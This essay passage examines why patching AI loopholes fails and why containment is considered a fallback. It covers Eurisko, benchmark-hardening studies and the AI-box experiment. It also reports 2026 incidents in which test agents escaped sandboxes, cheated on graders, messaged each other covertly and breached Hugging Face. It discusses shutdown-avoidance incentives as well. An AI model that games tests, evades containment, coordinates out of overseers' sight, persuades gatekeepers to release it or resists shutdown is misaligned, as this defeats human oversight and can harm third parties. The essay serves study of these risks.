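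Paul Christiano's reply concerned the first condition. He agreed that maximising some quantity while ruling out bad solutions with improvised penalties "looks totally doomed", so he thought people were unlikely ever to build such a system. He thought the argument counted against the whole approach of writing down a goal and having an AI maximise it. In his view, if nobody can explicitly define what people want, designers need a system that doesn't maximise anything explicitly defined. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced agents would "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He expected such agents to do so, including the one Christiano proposed, which does what its overseer would approve of, once somebody worked out its design in detail.

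Christiano was discussing plans for advanced AI, and his forecast may still hold there. But in ordinary training, developers do reward models for passing automated tests and then repair the tests when the models cheat.

### Loopholes that came back

An early case of patching against a machine's search comes from a wargame. *EURISKO* (1983), by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, describes a program of the same name that discovered rules of thumb by experiment. Lenat had used it to design fleets for an annual tournament of the game Traveller. The game's designers had calculated with a computer model that about 20 enormous ships made the best fleet, and most entrants in 1981 brought something similar. Eurisko's fleet won with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

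The fleet included one tiny ship so agile that no ordinary enemy could hit it. If a battle went badly, Lenat could leave that ship alone in the front line, withdraw the others for repairs and start again. The tournament directors responded by banning repairs, among other changes. Lenat ran Eurisko on the new rules, and in 1982 it produced a fleet made up mostly of very fast ships with no armour. His opponent in the final resigned without firing a shot. In a companion article, Lenat wrote that the rule changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". One of the new tricks was a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

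Eurisko's second win supports the claim that new loopholes replace old ones. It less clearly supports the claim that the new loopholes are close to the old ones, because the 1982 fleet was nearly the opposite of the 1981 fleet. Eurisko had learned from its simulated battles that designs close to an extreme usually win, and this general lesson still held after the rules changed. The program also had help from Lenat, who looked through its results about every 12 hours of running time, threw out bad ideas, and gave himself 60 percent of the credit. The directors were at a disadvantage because they had to announce the rules before the entrants designed their fleets, so Lenat moved second, like the codebreaker in Shannon's game.

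Lenat also had to deal with loopholes in his own program. One of Eurisko's rules of thumb rose almost to the top of its rankings by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it. Removing that access blocked a whole family of tricks at once, unlike the tournament directors' bans on particular designs.

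Arbital also points out that when a government outlaws a profitable practice, people often replace it with a very similar one that is barely legal. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether AI training produces the same behaviour. They wrote 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with the later amendments removed. They trained a language model to score as well as it could under each set of rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, the simulation added a written patch to the rules, and later plans that violated a patch earned nothing.

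In the 32 historical cases, the model's strategies matched an average of 61 percent of the loopholes that real authorities later closed. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring by as much as 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. The argument predicts this result if the model can find strategies that avoid the penalties.

The researchers ran five of the historical cases for 100 rounds instead of 10, and the model was still finding loopholes at the end. Many later plans reworded an old mechanism to comply with the patches, which often banned a visible feature of a plan and not what made it work. The highest scores mostly came early, though, so patching may have reduced the gains from exploiting loopholes. A language model simulated the consequences of each plan, and Liu and colleagues treat the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as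 a measure of real economic damage.

### Learning the pattern, or listing what is allowed

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong asked whether an AI could generalise from specific prohibitions, as a child shouted at for breaking a white vase learns not to break blue ones either. He imagined a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase, is forbidden to break white vases, and then breaks a blue one and later a red one. The robot could treat such prohibitions, or patches, as examples and work out what they have in common. Even the first patch requires some learning, since the robot has to recognise white vases in any room and any light. Armstrong wondered whether enough patches of different kinds (don't vacuum the cat, don't use bleach on paintings) would let an AI infer something as remote as "Don't imprison small children."

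If this worked, one lesson could cover many of the 60 bad strategies at once, and the 5 percent figure would no longer apply. But the AI might infer the wrong lesson. Armstrong worried that it might learn to manipulate the human. One commenter was more hopeful, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and a rule against breaking vases is simpler than a separate rule for each colour of vase. Another replied that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits its experience may be that it should get people to press the button. Armstrong apparently wrote in a later comment that he no longer really agreed with the post.

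The model that Liu and colleagues trained could read all the patches so far, but it still produced reworded versions of old loopholes, and its training rewarded it for doing so. Armstrong wanted the AI to adopt the general restriction as its own, so the result doesn't refute him. But it shows that an AI's ability to read a list of prohibitions doesn't prevent this behavior if its training rewards whatever the list leaves out.

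Arbital's remedy, which also helps with the omnipotence test, is to permit approved kinds of strategy instead of forbidding bad ones. The software team could permit its agent to change only the program's source files. With such a list, an oversight usually makes the agent less useful, not unsafe. The loss of usefulness may be large, since one reason to build a very capable AI is to get strategies that people haven't thought of.

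A permission can also be too broad. An agent with access only to the source files could write a program that detects the tests and returns the expected answers without fixing the fault. If the permitted category still allows many strategies, designers face the original problem on a smaller scale.

### Patching against an automated attacker

By 2026 researchers could automate the whole cycle of attack and repair. Benchmarks for AI agents usually rely on a verifier, a program that automatically checks whether the agent has completed a task. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks. They asked three leading models to pass the verifiers without doing the work or seeing the verifiers' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 percent. The verifiers for many of these tasks had several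 unrelated flaws. On a task that required a working virtual display, agents found three separate ways to fake the evidence that the display existed, and blocking one would have left the other two.

The researchers then built a loop of three AI agents. A hacker makes up to three attempts to pass the verifier without solving the task. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the verifier to reject the exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if the solver still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails, up to a limit of ten rounds. In the main version, the hacker could read the verifier's code for most of the run, and fixers on different tasks could share their repairs.

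A relatively weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, played both the hacker and the fixer. The researchers tested the results with stronger models, which either followed exploits that other people had documented or attacked without such hints. In KernelBench, agents write fast code for graphics processors, and in Terminal Bench, they do a wide range of jobs at the command line.

| Benchmark | Attack | Success before patching | Success after patching |
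|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Documented exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | No hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | No hints, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Documented exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | No hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |

The zeros for KernelBench are impressive, but the loop's final verifier was unusable because it rejected every honest solution in the test. To save effort, the researchers had replaced the honest solver there with a single reference solution, and the fixers blocked a standard method that this solution didn't use. One further repair relaxed the verifier so that it accepted 98 percent of Gemini's honest solutions and 92 percent of Claude's, and the attacks still failed. Progress was uneven across rounds. When earlier versions were relaxed in the same way, documented exploits succeeded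 17 percent of the time after round two, 41 percent after round five and never from round eight onwards.

Exploits may also have remained despite the zeros. The stronger models produced their KernelBench attacks once, and the researchers scored the same submissions against each version of the verifier. Zhong and colleagues justify this by saying that such attackers see neither the verifier nor its verdicts, so they would have submitted the same code anyway. But this means these models never searched for a way around the patches. The loop's own hacker did, and it was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds, some of which were for sharing repairs.

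On the 77 Terminal Bench tasks, patching the verifiers reduced the success rate of the most successful documented exploit from 87 percent to 73 percent. It also reduced the share of honest attempts that the verifiers accepted, from 76 percent to 65 percent. For some tasks, no patch to the verifier could have worked. One task required the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, and a verifier inside the same container can't distinguish that from an ordinary deletion.

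*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split with BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark and build an exploit for it. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. After another agent patched the benchmarks, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked again, its success fell by more than half on only four of the patched benchmarks. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, repeated patching cut the share of hackable tasks from near 100 percent to under 10 percent within three rounds, and to zero on two of them.

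Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the benchmarks were built. In the weaker ones, the agent and the scoring program often share an environment, so the agent can tamper with things the scoring program relies on. A patch stops one kind of tampering and leaves the rest. They describe such flaws as "design choices to be undone". The sounder benchmarks keep the agent away from the scoring, score by fixed rules and accept answers only in a strict format. The agent then has fewer ways to affect its score, so the domain is less rich and a list of patches has a better chance of covering it. But the researchers picked these four benchmarks after seeing their first-round results, so the benchmarks' success fits the explanation but isn't an independent test of it.

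The same explanation partly fits the hacker-fixer results. All the KernelBench tasks in the study share one verifier, so attacks on 100 tasks helped to improve a single program. Its final version contained repairs that fixers had made while working on 13 tasks. Some of those repairs changed the program's structure, for example by running the agent's code and the reference code in separate processes. Terminal Bench tasks vary much more, and a repair to one often doesn't help another. The documented exploits also differed, since those for Terminal Bench all came from people and mostly tampered with programs that the tests depend on. Differences between the verifiers may therefore not fully explain the gap between 0 and 39 percent.

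*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a later study (2026) of the same kind of loop, moves the grading out of the agent's environment before any patching begins. An attack then has to work through the outputs passed to the grader or the way the grader checks them. This is close to a list of permissions, because the designers decide what may be passed to the grader.

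Repeated rounds of attacking and patching usually stop when the attacker finds no more exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a language model whose developers ran an attacking agent on their training environments. The agent found many exploits that their existing clean-up had missed, and they kept fixing the environments until it could find no more in any of them. A single round of attacks can still find holes in other environments. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports successful attacks on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1.

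Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their loop can close only the exploits its hacker finds. They consider this less of a problem when the hacker and the model it guards against belong to the same generation, because models with similar training tend to find similar exploits. That argument does not apply to an agent far more capable than the hacker.

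## Why containment is said to be a fallback and not a plan

Designers who can't list every harmful strategy can try containment, or boxing, which means restricting the AI's channels to the outside world so that it can't act there. The software team could run its agent on a computer with no connection to the internet or to the rest of the company. The team would then have to foresee every way the agent might get out, rather than everything it might do.

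Arbital objects that if an AI would act on the internet given the chance, people who cut its connection are still hoping that a computation looking for ways to get online "returns no result". Designers who follow the planning rule close every channel they can think of, but the AI may find one that nobody thought of.

A box also needs openings to be useful. The team has to give its agent a broken program and take back a repaired one, which the company will then run on its own machines. Sealing the agent's computer doesn't protect the company from code that people take out themselves.

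Computer scientists faced the problem of unanticipated channels long before they had capable AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how somebody could run a borrowed program without letting it leak private data to the program's owner. The program might write the data to a file that the owner can read, which is easy to forbid. But it might also send the data through what Lampson called a covert channel, something not meant for communication, such as how heavily the program loads the machine.

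In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that confining superhuman machines was impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he wrote, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set him free.

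### Persuading the gatekeeper

Vinge's prisoner doesn't need a flaw in the walls to escape, because his captors listen to him. Many people who heard this argument replied that they could refuse to let an AI out, whatever it told them. In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to test this by playing the AI in a private text chat with a sceptic, who would play the gatekeeper and have sole power to release it. If the gatekeeper still refused after two hours, Yudkowsky would pay him. He played Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. According to the wiki entry *AI-box experiment*, he won both games and then lost two of three in a later round.

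The players in the first two games had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. After the second game, *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) set out a fuller protocol for future games. The AI player may lie but may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time but can resist however he likes, even by dropping out of character. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent.

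One subscriber to the mailing list called the protocol ridiculous and asked what would happen if the AI player lied about following it. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper had the final word on the rules and had to announce that he had let the AI out. That deals with faked results. Yudkowsky wanted the transcript kept secret so that nobody could read it and decide that the same argument wouldn't have worked on them, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from judging whether the argument would have moved a person guarding a real system, who would have far more to lose than a game.

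The games do show that at least some people who said there was no chance anybody could talk them into letting the AI out were wrong. A human player persuaded them in a couple of hours, so a superhuman AI should manage at least as much in the same conditions. But the games can't show how often persuasion works. Yudkowsky played only people who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, and he described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". Among later players' accounts, Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports a win as the AI, while *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* reports a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

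The rules also took away most of what a real gatekeeper would rely on. If he asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. If he tests a cure the AI has offered, the AI player decides what the test shows. He can't consult his friends, and he alone makes the decision. Yudkowsky designed these rules to test whether talk alone could work, and he suggested variants with committees. A laboratory could require several people to agree before releasing the AI, including some who never speak to it. The games are therefore a reason to count operators among the channels out of a box, but they are weak evidence of how easily an AI could escape through them when a laboratory has tried to prevent it.

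According to Arbital, people who imagine that an AI on a disconnected server would simply give up make the same mistake as amateur cipher designers. Yudkowsky instead asked what he would do if he were trapped there himself and kept trying to escape. Arbital makes the same criticism of plans that set several AIs to guard one another, because their proponents seldom consider how the AIs might cooperate.

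### Simulated worlds and oracles

Philosophers and AI researchers later studied how securely an AI could be contained. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed developing advanced AI inside a simulated world and watching it from outside before deciding whether to let it into ours. He concluded that a perfectly leakproof world would be impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to observe an AI to benefit from it, and whatever they observe can affect what they do.

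Chalmers was therefore also concerned about what information reached the AI. An AI that had never learned anything about people would find it harder to manipulate them. Developers of today's language models give up that protection from the start by training them on enormous amounts of human writing, including discussions of how an AI might get out of a box.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an oracle, a contained AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. They considered isolating its hardware, restricting the form of its answers, and resetting it so that it can't build up a plan or a relationship over many conversations. They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, partly because it could manipulate the people who question it.

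In the same year Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, connected Lampson's problem to Chalmers's in *Leakproofing the Singularity*. He proposed a protocol that would begin with very restricted communication and gradually loosen the restrictions. He claimed only that it might delay the harm while people got some benefit from the AI. Bostrom reached a similar view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He separated methods that limit what an AI can do, such as boxing, from methods that shape what it wants, and called the first kind "a temporary and auxiliary measure". Unless people intend to keep a superintelligence locked up forever, they will eventually have to get its goals right.

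By 2014, several of the people who had thought hardest about how to build a box for an AI did not recommend relying on one. They had arguments and thought experiments but no record of real systems trying to escape, so they could not say how long a good box would hold an AI of a given ability.

### An AI that does not look for a way out

Arbital turns this preference into a design rule, the non-adversarial principle, that the people running an advanced AI should never come into conflict with it. Designers who worry about an off-switch should first ask how to build an AI that wants the switch to exist, and only then plan how to guard the switch. Similarly, before they disconnect an AI from the internet, they should try to build one that would do nothing harmful if it got access.

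The principle still allows designers to use a box. Arbital compares a box to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but no operator would plan a meltdown and rely on the shell to contain it. Arbital would likewise keep an AI under development off the internet, and perhaps put its processors in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. If the AI then tried to get out, its designers should be astonished and look for the assumption that had failed, even if the box had held.

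One reason for this order is that if an AI searches for ways to hurt people, its designers built that search and are paying to run it. The search wastes computing power if it finds nothing, and if it finds something, the designers have failed to contain a danger they didn't need to create. The *Omnipotence test* is based on the same idea.

Arbital concedes that nobody knows how to follow the principle in general, and uses a shutdown button to explain why. Suppose an AI's only goal is to fetch coffee. It has no wish to survive for its own sake, but "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so it would rather nobody pressed the button. Designers can try to correct this with special clauses:

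- If they make the AI want a shutdown button to exist, it will still want nobody to press it.
- If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want that, it will want people not to want it.
- If they make it want to switch off after somebody presses the button, it may first build a second agent to fetch the coffee.

Simply rewarding the AI for shutting down fails too. Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the AI and it thinks it has a 90 percent chance of succeeding, so carrying on is worth 0.9. The designers add a reward r for shutting down after somebody presses the button. If r is less than 0.9, the AI gains by keeping people away from the button. If r is more than 0.9, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by frightening them. If r is 0.9, it has no preference, but its chance of fetching the coffee changes all the time, so the designers would have to keep adjusting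 r. Even then, the AI would have no reason to repair the button if it broke.

The designers could instead try to build an AI that never thinks about the button. Arbital expects this to be difficult too. An AI that looks for the best explanation of what it sees will probably find one that includes the button, because the button exists. More generally, if the AI is smart enough, a wide search for ways to fetch coffee will include a search for ways to avoid being stopped. This is the nearest unblocked strategy problem again, except that the designers are patching what the AI wants instead of what it does.

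The principle therefore ranks the designers' aims without giving them a way to achieve the first one. Arbital calls that "a major open problem". A developer who fully accepts the principle still has to decide what to do with an AI whose goals nobody can verify, and will probably try to contain it.

### What a box is still good for

Defenders of containment can accept that no single barrier is perfect and add more barriers. Suppose a box has three, and each stops nine attempts in ten. If the barriers fail independently and the agent has to get past all three in one attempt, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. But if it can keep its progress after each barrier, it needs only about ten tries at each, or about 30 in total. The attacker in Arbital's password story had the same advantage once he learned to guess the password one character at a time.

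Layers also give people more chances to notice an escape attempt. If each failed try has a 5 percent chance of setting off an alarm, an agent that fails 27 times has about a 25 percent chance of going undetected, and one that fails 999 times has practically none. So a layered box works best when the agent loses its progress after a failed attempt and somebody responds to the alarm. The barriers' independence matters too, because if one flaw or stolen password opens all three, the agent effectively faces a single barrier with a 10 percent chance of failure.

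Narrowing an AI's output channel helps because it limits how much information the AI can send, however intelligent it is. Ten yes-or-no answers from an oracle carry at most ten bits. They can form at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences, and the oracle's operators could in principle consider beforehand what they would do after each one. A page of 2,000 characters from an ordinary keyboard can be any of about 10³⁹⁵⁵ texts.

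Limiting the number of messages doesn't limit the harm that one of them can do, though. If engineers ask whether a new reactor is safe and build it as soon as they hear yes, one false bit can cause an accident. The operators also have to close the side channels. An oracle that chooses when to answer can send extra information through the delay, as the password program did, so they should release its answers at fixed times. The software team can't use an outlet this narrow, because it needs whole programs from its agent.

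The case for containment is strongest for systems that are not superhuman at everything. A box may hold such a system for months, and if the system tries to escape and fails, the developers learn that it is not what they had hoped while they can still change it. Arbital's reactor analogy is compatible with this use of containment. It is an argument against plans that rely on people to keep defeating an AI that keeps searching for a way out.

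### The test environments that failed in 2026

In 2026 some real cases supported this argument. In April Anthropic told a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to try to escape from a restricted environment. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), the model got out, reached the internet, sent a message to the researcher in charge and posted details online of what it had done. Anthropic had not asked for everything the model did after it escaped.

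On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed an escape that nobody had asked for. During a test of their hacking ability, its models left an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that on 20 July the company had described a separate case, in which it paused an unreleased model that had left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

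OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers elsewhere. They were supposed to work separately, but they had found a way to leave messages for each other and used it to share discoveries and divide up the work. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

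Much of this did not help the agents. Many had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they believed that the grading program would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so these agents had nothing left to gain. An AI can therefore be badly wrong about its own interests and still escape containment.

People already knew of some of the weaknesses the agents exploited, but not all of them. OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents left it through previously unknown flaws in a supporting service. But an OpenAI team had noticed agents with forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, responders to an alert linked suspicious activity to the hacking test, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. After an outage in early July, the company blocked the routes it knew about, rebuilt the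 service and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents were reaching the internet again by another route. Later, inside OpenAI's own network, they also used a flaw that was already public.

The case supports the warning about unnamed channels. It also fits the arithmetic of layers well, because the agents kept their progress by sharing it and the alarms that went off didn't end the attempt. The case doesn't show that layers are useless. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, and that the software and instructions around its public products can make such behaviour over 100 times rarer. Both figures come from tests that the company ran afterwards, when it knew what to look for. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026)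 describes a six-day inquiry into the agents' behaviour that outside researchers carried out on OpenAI's premises.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six (about one in 23,500) in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. These runs affected three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that helped run the tests.

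In this case, a configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet from the start, and neither company knew. The models had been told to break into a fictional target and that they had no internet access, so they mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape. It also says the models used only basic techniques that any security professional would know, such as exploiting weak passwords.

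The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised this and carried on. Another suspected it early but then convinced itself otherwise. The newest stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. The company sees this as consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. Some of OpenAI's agents found the shared messages, judged the activity unethical and refused to join in. That is what Arbital means by an AI that doesn't need its box. But across thousands of runs, a developer needs every agent to behave this way, because even a few that don't can cause harm.

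Both companies had told their models to attack something. A test of hacking ability is a search for harmful strategies, which nobody should run under the non-adversarial principle, and the companies had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. Anthropic acknowledges that such testing is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", so the safety of these tests depended on containment. A developer could avoid relying on containment by not measuring dangerous abilities, but would then have to release models without knowing what they can do. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security goal, and says that no single control should count as fully robust. Anthropic concluded that more layers, including checks of every connection and live monitoring, could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely.

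European regulators treated the incidents as a possible breach of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce their risks. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies, but said that in its first requests the office asked leading developers, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. In July OpenAI could have shown that it had tested its environment, but its models could still have broken out of it.

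It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, since it exempts research, and some lawyers think it does not (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. By then the Commission had only sent its requests and was still assessing the replies.

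## The objection that security is the wrong model

Some alignment researchers accept that a hostile superintelligence would find a way around any containment system or list of prohibitions, but they don't think AI design should be based on that threat. A bank plans for thieves because thieves already exist, whereas a developer who starts training a model doesn't yet face an adversary trying to defeat the training. Whether one ever appears depends partly on the developer's choices. These critics worry that designers who plan as if the adversary already existed will work on the wrong problems.

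### A strong maximiser and a hostile one

Paul Christiano raised the objection early, in comments under Arbital's page on the safety mindset. He accepted the assumption the page defended, that a maximiser may maximise very well, but complained that the page didn't defend the more speculative assumption that any impressive training run may produce a malicious superintelligence. Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky often applied the security mindset to designs that had no adversary, in order to argue that one would appear. For example, Yudkowsky had repeatedly argued that a sophisticated search for the x that maximises some function f(x) would tend to produce outputs meant to influence the wider world.

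Christiano then separated two ways in which training can go wrong:

- Developers optimise a system for some target, the system achieves it, and they don't like the result.
- Developers optimise a system for some target but get an agent that pursues a different one, which merely went along with the intended target during training.

Schmidhuber's compression goal, with its endless encrypted zeros, is an example of a bad target. Christiano thought most serious people would also accept that training can give an agent a different target from the intended one, and might even accept that it usually does. He did not think they would see this as similar to defending a computer against an attacker.

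Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to evolution. Suppose people use a huge amount of computing power to make small changes to a program that can become anything a computer can run, and keep the changes that bring better results. He expected this to produce a superintelligence that did not share the standard used to select it, as happened with humans. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on their genes, yet people need technical training to understand that standard and feel no particular loyalty to it once they do. Yudkowsky allowed that developers can train a program whose goal is close enough to winning at Go, but only within the small world of the board.

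Yudkowsky also defended the comparison with cryptography. When an AI's target is bad, its designers have to foresee what it will find, so their search competes with its search. A sufficiently advanced AI whose target differs from the intended one may deliberately behave as though the two were the same. Designers who have removed every difference they noticed between the targets are then in the position of programmers who have fixed every security hole they know about. Yudkowsky wanted designers to write down why they believed the remaining difference was small and to let other people attack the reasoning.

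That advice is good whether or not an adversary ever appears. But his case for expecting one relies mainly on a comparison with evolution, which the critics have attacked ever since.

### More ability than the argument needs

Christiano also objected to Arbital's emphasis on efficiency. He had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that needed an agent better than people at everything, and he didn't think such an agent posed a different kind of safety problem. If anything, he thought, assuming one makes the problem easier. He was willing to assume, at least as a first step, that an AI's judgement was as good as an average college graduate's in every area, and he traced many of his disagreements with Yudkowsky to this assumption. It lets designers rely on the AI to understand an ordinary request, whereas an AI that is brilliant at engineering but poor at predicting people might misread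 one and do great harm.

In a comment on Arbital's page about advanced agents, Christiano added that Yudkowsky often thought the hard problems arose with agents that were not yet efficient, especially at predicting human behaviour. He accused Yudkowsky of switching between two views: that designers should concentrate on extremely powerful agents, and that most of the difficulty comes at intermediate levels, when AIs are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Christiano wanted methods of control that would work across a wide range of abilities.

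Yudkowsky conceded that efficiency was often a stronger assumption than people's conclusions needed. He kept the concept because he found it extremely plausible that enough cognitive power would bring efficiency, and because market prices and game-playing programs offered understandable precedents. The concept also supported his shorthand for debates and let him distinguish superintelligences from corporations. These are good reasons to teach the idea, but only the first concerns what future AIs will be like, and it leaves open how much cognitive power is enough.

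Even if an AI's abilities are patchy, the planning rule mostly holds, because the AI may still find the particular hole that a safeguard depends on it missing, and designers usually can't tell in advance where its abilities will be weak. But patchy abilities are a reason to doubt the habit of testing every proposal against an agent with no weaknesses, because a design can pass that test and still fail with an AI that misunderstands people.

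### What caution costs

People who argue for the security mindset usually weigh the extra work against the risk of an attack. Christiano thought that AI researchers instead had to choose which kind of failure to work on. Some problems with existing proposals seemed very likely to make them fail. For example, a method might make AI systems 100 times as expensive to run, or might work only if AI development took an unlikely course. Other problems seemed troubling mainly from a security perspective. He worked on the first kind and thought that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were more interested in the second.

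The choice depends on how much each option would raise a project's chance of success. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a project has a 50 percent chance of failing because its method is too expensive and, independently, a 10 percent chance of failing because the AI finds an obscure hole. Its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent. The team has time to cut either the risk from expense to 40 percent or the risk from the hole to 5 percent. Work on expense raises the chance of success to 54 percent, and work on the hole raises it to only 47.5 percent.

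Now suppose the hole has a 90 percent chance of ruining the project. The chance of success starts at 5 percent. Work on expense raises it to 6 percent, while halving the risk from the hole raises it to 27.5 percent. Christiano and Yudkowsky could therefore agree on how to calculate these chances and still recommend opposite research programmes.

Christiano asked anyone who wanted to put obscure failures first to show that these failures would doom the project if left until later, or that they were more likely or easier to fix than other failures. He thought the attempts so far relied on implausible claims about future progress, especially about how sudden it would be. He planned to stay fairly unconservative until researchers knew which approaches could work at all, and then to move towards the security mindset. He guessed that the same order would have suited early cryptography, when the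 first job was to find ideas for practical secure communication.

Christiano's plan depends on having time to change course. An army whose cipher is compromised can adopt another, just as Kerckhoffs expected armies to change keys. Developers may not get a second attempt if their first very capable AI turns against them. So if that AI might arrive soon after the first workable methods, they have to begin the security work earlier than Christiano proposed.

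### Whether training thinks back

In 2023 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom from AI at about 5 percent, wrote a reply to a podcast on which Yudkowsky had argued that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. In the part on the security mindset, Pope pointed out that a defence that stops 99 percent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. A training method that gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time has no such opponent. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score, doesn't change its tendencies to defeat the developer. Pope therefore considered such a method very close to a full solution.

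Whether 99 percent is enough depends on how often developers use the method. If they train 100 powerful AIs and the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 turn out well is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Pope expected developers to improve on 99 percent by training several models and having them check one another. With three independent models, two or more would go wrong in only about one case in 3,400. But a mistake in their shared data could make all three go wrong, even without an adversary.

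Pope also doubted that intuitions from security apply to machine learning, which tolerates changes that would ruin other kinds of engineering. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, add together the changes from separate rounds of training to get a model with several skills, or double a model's size without breaking it. Reordering the steps of a cryptographic protocol, by contrast, usually produces nonsense and sometimes a serious security hole. These examples show that models survive many careless changes, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when something searches for the most damaging change, which was Shannon's worry.

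Pope agreed that clever users could make ChatGPT misbehave, but he stressed that it was the users who searched for inputs that made the model break its rules. The model did not steer ordinary conversations towards such inputs. He also did not think that good values require perfect resistance to attack. Extreme pain or starvation could make even a very moral person act badly, but people try to stay out of such situations. He expected it to be much easier to build an AI that avoids corrupting inputs than one that is immune to all of them.

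Matthew Gray replied to Pope in the comments that computer security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system is "thinking back", and that the whole point of artificial intelligence is to build a system that thinks. Pope answered that the laws governing training don't think back. He agreed that if developers had already created a misaligned AI, they would face an adversary and need the security mindset.

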